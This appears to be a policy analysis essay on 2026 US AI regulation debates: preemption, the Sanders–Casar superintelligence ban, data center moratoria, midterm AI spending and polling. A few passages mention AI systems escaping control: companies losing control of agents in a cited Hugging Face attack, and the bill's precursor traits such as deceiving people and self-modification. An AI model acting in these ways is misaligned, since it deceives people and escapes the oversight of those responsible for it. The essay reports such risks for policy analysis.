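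A federal floor would be easy to apply where the rules differ by a single number. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, so the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would replace California's. Massachusetts's proposed evaluations every 120 days would stand, since the federal assessments come only every six months. Whole statutes are harder to compare. If a state required more frequent evaluations but let the company choose any evaluator, a court would have to decide whether that was more protective than a six-monthly review by a licensed evaluator. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would make that judgment.

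A federal floor would help companies less than the July bill, because they would still have to track every stricter state law. At the December conference, Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, argued for one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that Congress could achieve that by matching the strongest state protections. If the federal duties were that strong, states would have little to add under a floor.

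The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire on January 3, 2027, along with every other bill this Congress has not passed. Trahan would then have to introduce her version in a House where Democrats hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173.

Passage will be harder in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats and most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted yes, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

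Trump's position is uncertain. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier safety bill, which then failed. In June Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the administration was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Since then the administration has forced two models off the market and signed an accord whose signatories accept that its steps may become law. It might accept audits in exchange for broad preemption, but Trahan's floor removes much of what it would gain.

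Democrats also have to settle who will write the bill. Cantwell will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would give her principles more weight than they had when Thune negotiated without her. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own authority. A special panel could more easily combine safety rules with liability, which usually belongs to the Judiciary Committee. Without one, the two will probably stay in separate bills. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help draft legislation.

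State legislatures may act first. Democrats will fully control six more state governments in 2027, and Fiefia, who defeated a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. The bill would require developers to publish their safety protocols, report incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop Utah from enforcing the protocol and reporting duties. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could keep any of those duties that were stricter than the federal ones.

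## Proposals to ban superintelligence, pause development and limit data centers

The frontier safety bills would let companies keep building more capable models if they accept outside checks. In September 2026 several politicians asked for a halt instead. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development, six months after introducing a separate bill to stop data center construction. Steve Bannon wanted slower development and a complete break with China. The heads of the leading companies said they would like to slow down together.

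### Coxon's resignation and the politicians' replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports his view that many OpenAI staff had not grasped the danger, while Anthropic understood it and raced anyway for fear that someone less careful would get there first. Coxon hoped American companies would agree on a pace of development, and thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. His posts had drawn more than 170 million views by late September.

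Coxon's account is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared what competition would lead it to do later. He also left before his shares vested, so he had no stake in Anthropic's valuation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

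A week later, the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly, where Sanders and Bannon spoke to nearly 300 people. The nonprofit had published a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. President Trump did not change his position. He had called AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax" and supporters of a slowdown "treasonists", according to Hindustan Times. Vice President JD Vance said on the day of the assembly that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop on their own. That is a fair challenge to executives who say their own products could kill everyone, though rivals would overtake any company that stopped alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the laboratories to police themselves and warned that hasty legislation would lose the race to China.

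An online backlash against safety groups grew at the same time. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts and traced many of them to accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He sympathizes with the safety side. Because he chose accounts that were already spreading the message, his data show who repeated it but are only weak evidence of coordination.

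### What the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban lesser systems with certain dangerous abilities, and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

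The sponsors have already had to revise their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated September 3, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By September 23, the definition required AI to exceed human abilities across most domains. The first version might have covered a model that only equaled a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant. The second still doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field.

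The bill also counts any system able to destroy or disempower humanity as superintelligence. Regulators could not test for that directly, so they would have to infer it from smaller abilities.

Bernie Sanders' bill would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. A system that shows even one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. The magazine is libertarian and opposes the bill, but its main objection, that the bill would outlaw existing AI, is based on the sponsors' own press release. In it, they said that current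 models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list.

If the sponsors described those models correctly, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Casar says it would not pause all AI. That is true of small or specialized systems, but the leading general-purpose models seem unlikely to stay legal.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and the new department could adjust the threshold every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this rule would stop a company from retraining an existing model to fix a safety flaw.

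The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place, so its length would depend on the president. A president who opposed the law could end the pause early by adopting weak rules, and one who neglected the department could unintentionally prolong it for years.

Under the bill, executives and others who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some people could be banned from the industry for ten years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and that the department could order them to disconnect or disable a system. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve a company.

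Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms with those for building nuclear weapons illegally. But the bill's phrase "could lead to" is too unclear a standard for a 20-year sentence for recklessness. An engineer can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but may not learn that a model can deceive people until after training it.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

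Both versions are still in committee and will expire with this Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to take up the ban on the first day of the next Congress. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Casar proposed it just after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was speeding up the research. A narrower bill could define the forbidden activity more carefully, but engineers already use AI to write much of the code for the next model, so Congress would have to decide how much human direction is enough to keep that work legal.

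### Bannon's plan and the companies' slowdown

Bannon has made demands but has not offered a bill. Texas Public Radio reports that he wants slower development, a national regulatory organization and a "quarantine" of the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. He has not said how much development should slow or what the regulator could forbid. Export controls could enforce the ban on selling chips, and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that officials can also extend them to a chatbot's foreign users.

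Expelling Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories would slow the companies far more than most of the safety rules they oppose. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become American citizens. Those who have not would probably take their knowledge to Chinese companies if expelled.

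The heads of the companies prefer a coordinated slowdown. Elon Musk has joined Amodei and Altman in endorsing "pacing", an idea that more than 1,000 laboratory employees backed in July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. None of these statements sets a date, a penalty or a limit on the pace of development. Each also depends on rivals doing the same, so an executive can make it without having to slow down while the rivals refuse.

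Sanders's office has pointed to AI companies' earlier promises to halt development if their models became hard to operate safely, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to honor them. Later that month, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. This partly answers the complaint, because the company gave up the release but not the research behind it.

### A halt to data center construction

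Sanders had tried a different approach in March, with the support of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. His Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site that has a capacity above 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and uses very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. This second test does not mention AI, so it could include a supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

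The bill's moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws meeting its conditions and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and prevent AI from displacing workers. They would also have to ensure that new data centers do not raise anyone's electricity bill or worsen climate change, have local consent, use union labor and receive no subsidies. Taken literally, some of these conditions are close to impossible to meet, since a data center that draws any power from a gas plant adds to climate change. The moratorium could therefore become permanent.

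The proposal sets no fines. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the permit condition would have little effect on a company that did not plan to build again. The proposal would also ban exports of AI chips for data centers in any country without comparable laws. No country has such laws, so the ban would cut off Japan and Britain as well as China, which goes further than Bannon asks.

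### The evidence on extinction

Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Hubinger puts it above 10 percent within a decade. These are informed opinions, and surveys show that such opinions vary widely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey, covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. About 15 percent of those invited took part, and people worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

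The wording also affected the results, which is a reason for caution in relying on them. Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same outcome arising specifically from a failure to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice that for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Respondents were evidently reporting their level of concern more than a calculated probability.

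*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. Accelerationists could cite the lower figure, but superforecasters have underestimated progress in AI. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. The specialists also greatly underestimated the chance, at 8.6 percent.

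There is no history of similar events to check these numbers against. The attack on Hugging Face is firmer evidence that companies can lose control of agents, but it cannot be used to calculate a probability of extinction. A reader can reasonably conclude that the risk is too large to ignore and that nobody knows whether it is closer to 0.4 percent or 20 percent.

A high risk estimate also does not show that a particular ban would work. The case for a pause depends on what governments and researchers would do with the time. If the risk is 5 percent and a one-year pause produces neither a treaty nor better safety methods, companies would then resume the same race with nearly the same risk.

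### The evidence on jobs

The findings in Sanders's data center bill include predictions by AI executives. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Amodei said it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Both men's companies sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in customers believing these forecasts.

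Studies of actual employment find a smaller effect, concentrated among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared jobs within the same firm to exclude the effect of changes to the whole firm, such as a fall in sales. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed.

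A relative fall of 13 percent can be a smaller absolute fall. If a company increased its young staff in unexposed jobs from 100 to 110, its young staff in exposed jobs would have gone from 100 to about 96. Other causes also can't all be ruled out. Technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Both may have hurt software jobs more than other jobs in the same firm.

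Research published in 2026 offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in January that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined mainly because fewer of them were finding jobs, and that layoffs explained little of the decline. In March, Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined government survey data with records of the tasks people give to Claude. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by about 14 percent, but that result was barely statistically significant.

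Anthropic has a stake in the answer, though the finding fits poorly with its chief executive's warning. These studies also use data from before the long-running agents of late 2026, so they provide little evidence about what happens next.

Neither a ban on superintelligence nor a pause would directly address this kind of job loss, because employers could keep replacing junior staff with models that companies had already released. A pause would mainly prevent the larger losses that executives predict from future systems. Hiring subsidies or a tax on the companies' gains would be more useful to young workers who cannot find a first job now.

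### The evidence on electricity bills

Data centers can raise or lower household electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires and equipment and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so these fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A typical home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $90 toward them. If a data center buys another billion kilowatt-hours and the grid has room, the same costs are spread over more sales and the home's share falls to about $82. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year to serve the data center and charges all customers the same rate, the home's share rises to about $106.

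Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2025) found the first effect in data on American states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew. Demand growth of 10 percent was associated with prices about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or roughly $5 a month less for the same home. The study covers all growth in demand, not data centers alone, and companies may choose to build where power is cheap. Its data also end before the largest recent increase reached customers.

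That increase came in PJM, a power grid that serves about 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor recalculated the auction for 2025–26 without data centers and found that they had added $9.3 billion, or 63 percent of the total cost. If households bore a third of that, they would pay nearly $50 a person for the year. However, some of the demand was only forecast, and some of those data centers may never open.

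Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In 2024, the state legislature's audit commission concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of their electricity service. But it estimated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

The populist complaint about bills is therefore well founded where new demand exceeds supply, but much weaker for the country as a whole. It is a reason to charge data centers for the equipment they need. In the example, if the data center paid the extra $300 million, other customers would still benefit because it would also pay a share of the older costs.

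### The power of a few firms

These proposals conflict with populists' other main complaint, that AI concentrates power in a few companies. During the Sanders–Casar pause, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep selling models they had already released, unless the ban on precursor traits removed them. A challenger with a large unreleased model could not enter the market. A halt to construction would also make the data centers Amazon, Microsoft and Google already own more valuable. Sanders could reply that the approval system would later put these companies under public control, but until then the law would protect them from competition.

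### The accelerationist reply

Accelerationists object first that patients may die during a pause while waiting for treatments that better AI would have found. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs, and the bill would spare many specialized tools. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But general-purpose models now also contribute to research, and the bill would stop the development of their successors.

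A one-year pause might delay a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year. Safety advocates would answer that cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save, on average, 800,000 of the world's eight billion lives. The arithmetic is right, but the same reasoning can justify stopping almost anything that someone thinks has a tiny chance of causing catastrophe. The dispute therefore depends on whether the pause would reduce the risk at all, which the surveys do not measure.

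Their second argument comes from history. Andreessen is right that earlier machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that had not existed in 1940. But national totals can hide local losses. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. *The American Conservative* notes that many right-wing skeptics think of globalization, which displaced workers in particular towns while the country grew richer. History is also a poor guide if AI can learn the new jobs as fast as employers create them.

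Accelerationists argue that a country that stops alone hands the lead to rivals, above all China. Sanders and Casar would have the State Department seek international agreements, but their domestic ban would not depend on one. Trump told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, so his administration would be unlikely to negotiate such agreements. The accelerationists' objection is strong against a permanent ban without a treaty but weaker against a short pause, because a country with a clear lead could pause briefly and stay ahead.

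### Why data center limits may be the wrong tool

Some safety advocates oppose limits on data centers even though they want to slow AI development. The limits would apply equally to data centers used to train dangerous models and those used to serve ordinary customers. Companies could also train their next models in the data centers they already have, and better methods let them train a stronger model on the same chips each year. If construction moved abroad, American inspectors would lose access to it. Sanders's export clause is meant to keep construction from moving, but it could not restrict chips that foreign companies already own.

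The safety argument for monitoring data centers is stronger than the one for stopping them. Large clusters of chips are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so governments could count them to check that everyone was obeying a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, has proposed an international agreement that relies on such monitoring.

Populists disagree about who benefits locally from data centers. Virginia's audit commission found that a typical data center employs about 1,500 workers at peak construction but only about 50 once it opens, which explains why the building trades want more of them and other unions see little benefit. The commission also found that in places with established data centers, they supplied up to 31 percent of local revenue. A national moratorium would prevent towns that want this revenue from allowing new data centers.

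Many elected Republicans prefer to make data centers pay extra for power or generate their own. The White House has voluntary pledges from companies on power costs, and NPR reported in September that the House was about to vote on a bill to protect customers from price rises caused by data centers. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters who approved local restrictions in November were mostly worried about utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure. A company could address these concerns by paying for its own power plant and building farther from homes, and still use the site to train the kind of system Sanders wants to ban.

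## The 2026 midterm elections and opinion polls as evidence

Accelerationists, populists and safety advocates all claim public support, and each camp can cite results from the elections of November 3, 2026. Most of the candidates whom Leading the Future supported won. The candidates who wrote two state AI laws also won, and voters sided against data centers in nearly every local contest over them. Opinion polls also show wide support for regulating AI. The results and polls are weak evidence of which rules people want or how many votes depend on the issue.

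### What the networks raised and spent

Four networks of political groups spent money specifically to influence AI policy. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit, gives totals for the two largest, and Gage lists the populists' results. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports Public First's fundraising. The populists had much smaller budgets (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*; UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*; Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

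| Network | Raised | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (accelerationist) | $140 million committed | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won |
| Public First (safety) | $80 million, half from Anthropic | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won |
| Guardrails Alliance (populist) | $5 million at launch | At least $1.3 million, on two House races | All 5 of its general-election targets lost |
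| Tomorrow Together (populist) | Unclear | At least $2.5 million, on two Senate races | All 6 of its targets lost |

Other totals are lower. Gage counts $72.3 million in federal spending records, of which $27.9 million came from the accelerationist side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's total of $79 million. The networks' own figures probably include costs that those records leave out, such as staff. By both Bloomberg's count and Gage's, the groups that want more regulation outspent Leading the Future. But its donors Andreessen and Horowitz also gave elsewhere, contributing $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

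Leading the Future's $140 million included money it never received. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) points out that the network said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to federal regulators. Some of the difference may have gone to its nonprofit arm, which can keep its donors secret. Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and told them that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" (quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*). Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

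### Safe seats and advertisements that left out AI

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins in 48 races is weak evidence of public support, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight in close races would have the same record if it lost seven of the close races.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. But it had supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who kept a contested seat against a Republican whom Public First backed, so Gage slightly overstates the network's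 losses in writing that it lost every competitive general-election race it entered.

Spending on safe seats can still buy influence, since the party primary is the real contest there. According to an Intercept analysis that HR NEWS summarizes, Leading the Future and Public First put $50.7 million into primaries, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. CNBC found earlier in the year that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries.

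But voters in those primaries were often not choosing an AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement by the network's Republican arm that called Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". The network's spending also does not guarantee a candidate's loyalty. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

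Results for the candidates Public First backed followed party lines. The Democrats won, including Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Most of the Republicans lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If support for AI safety had decided these races, it should have helped the Republicans too.

### Scott Wiener and Alex Bores

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. His win puts an expert on frontier AI law in Congress, but San Francisco is so Democratic that the result is weak evidence of what voters elsewhere think of his bills.

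Alex Bores's defeat in June is harder to interpret. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) put the total from both sides at $27 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you".

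Accelerationists can say that they defeated Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. But his opponent, Lasher, also wanted regulation, and he supports a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to an article on the website of Encode AI, the safety group that sponsored SB 53.

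Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, went further in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's organization favors regulation, and his account leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent on Bores. Candidates also tend to become better known as a campaign goes on.

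The uncertainty itself hurts Leading the Future, which was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake made legislators afraid to oppose it by visibly defeating a few of them. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argued in April that this strategy fails if people can endlessly dispute whether the money decided the race. He added that even if Bores lost, other moderates might conclude that a fight with accelerationists brought free publicity and safety donors.

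### The populists' perfect record

Gage's "11 for 11" tally for the two populist groups counts Jon Husted twice, because both groups opposed him in the Ohio Senate race. They had ten targets, nine of them Republicans. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in the same election and gained six governorships. As Gage warns, most of the nine might have lost without any populist advertising.

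The most informative result is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, because a Democratic wave cannot explain it. Guardrails Alliance spent money opposing him and $300,000 supporting his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. But one local race cannot show that AI money has become toxic to Democrats in general.

The perfect record also leaves out Alliance for a Better Future, a group on the right. It supported three Republican Senate candidates, Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and all three lost. Gage calls the group "pro-AI", but Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes it as a coalition of family and conservative organizations, including the Heritage Foundation, that formed to oppose "regulatory and legal amnesty" for AI companies.

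Neither account mentions a second group with the same name. The most likely explanation is that there is only one organization and Gage has put it in the wrong camp, perhaps because it spends money on Republicans. If so, its three defeats count against right-wing populists, not accelerationists. They also suggest that party mattered more than a group's position on AI.

### The votes on data centers

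Voters had their most direct say on AI in 41 local contests across ten states, on measures ranging from outright bans to zoning rules. The side opposing development won 40 of them. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) explains that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects.

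Trackers report different totals because they count different measures and some results came in late. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a second tally, with 33 restrictions passed or ahead and about a dozen contests still uncounted. It also reports that some votes were only advisory.

These places are not representative of the country, because more than half of the contests were in Ohio and measures usually reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts communities' right to refuse data centers but objects to using the results to argue for a national ban. That is a fair reading, because residents who reject a local data center over its noise have not voted on frontier AI.

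However, in an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent of respondents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their own communities, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Populists therefore have good evidence that people in both parties dislike data centers, but weaker evidence that they would support a nationwide halt.

### Did AI decide votes?

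All sides most often quote the figure from NBC's exit poll, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though only 23 percent called them crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reported that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, but this is probably not separate confirmation, because the two networks have long shared one exit poll.

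By contrast, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (quoted by Mills). The two findings are compatible if the pollsters asked different questions. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call the economy, corruption and data centers all major factors, while those who must pick the most important issue will mostly pick the economy. Cygnal's respondents still put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

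The exit poll also does not show which way the issue moved voters. Most Republicans told CBS they would oppose a data center in their area, and most of them voted Republican anyway. In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred Democratic House candidates by 48 percent to 25 percent, and the link held after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That is better evidence of an effect, though a single survey cannot show whether people disliked data centers first or took their view from candidates they already supported.

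Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the Republican Senate campaign committee warned before the election that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". A campaign committee has little reason to invent a weakness in its own candidate, so data centers probably lost Husted some votes.

Analysts disagree about what the national result showed about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, added that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. Merchant (2026), in the populist account *A generative election*, sees a public united against AI. Hashim's view fits the numbers best, but politicians may act on the belief that AI decided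 the election whether or not it did.

### What polls show about regulation

Poll results on regulation depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer, and the simplest questions bring the largest majorities. The Pew Research Center, which is nonpartisan and designs its own surveys, reported in April 2025 that 58 percent of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Alliance for a Better Future claims in its launch video that 83 percent of Americans are worried about "where AI is headed". That figure is much less useful because it would also include people who fear that China will win the AI race.

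Support for AI rules does not fall much when a poll question mentions a drawback. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had little reason to favor the slower option, since Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded it to strengthen the United States in its competition with China.

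*Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, included the question "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Respondents chose safety over innovation by 76 percent to 12, and Republicans did so by 73 percent to 18. The results do not name the survey's sponsor. The wording is looser than Gallup's, since it does not mention any drawback, and "safety" could mean protecting children from chatbots or preventing human extinction. The public already strongly favored safety in 2025, and the new results are so close to that year's that they show no sign of a further shift toward it, despite a year of hacking incidents.

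Accelerationists would object that neither question mentioned China. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option also included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose caution and national security together. A fairer question would have mentioned that caution might let China take the lead.

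Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told WIRED in April 2026 that 90 percent of the Illinois residents his group had polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group was campaigning against SB 3444, and "exempt" is a harsh description of a bill that still allowed suits over reckless conduct and smaller harms. More people might support a shield if pollsters described one with strong conditions. The poll does show that a company asking for protection starts with the public against it, but not whether people would choose strict liability over negligence, which is what lawmakers have to decide.

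Polls about a ban are the hardest to turn into policy. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Pro-Human Assembly, reported in October 2025 that 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or should never be built. That total combines people who would allow it once that condition was met with people who want a permanent ban. A year later, a study by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Voters who oppose this may not want to imprison executives for it, as the Sanders–Casar bill would in some cases.
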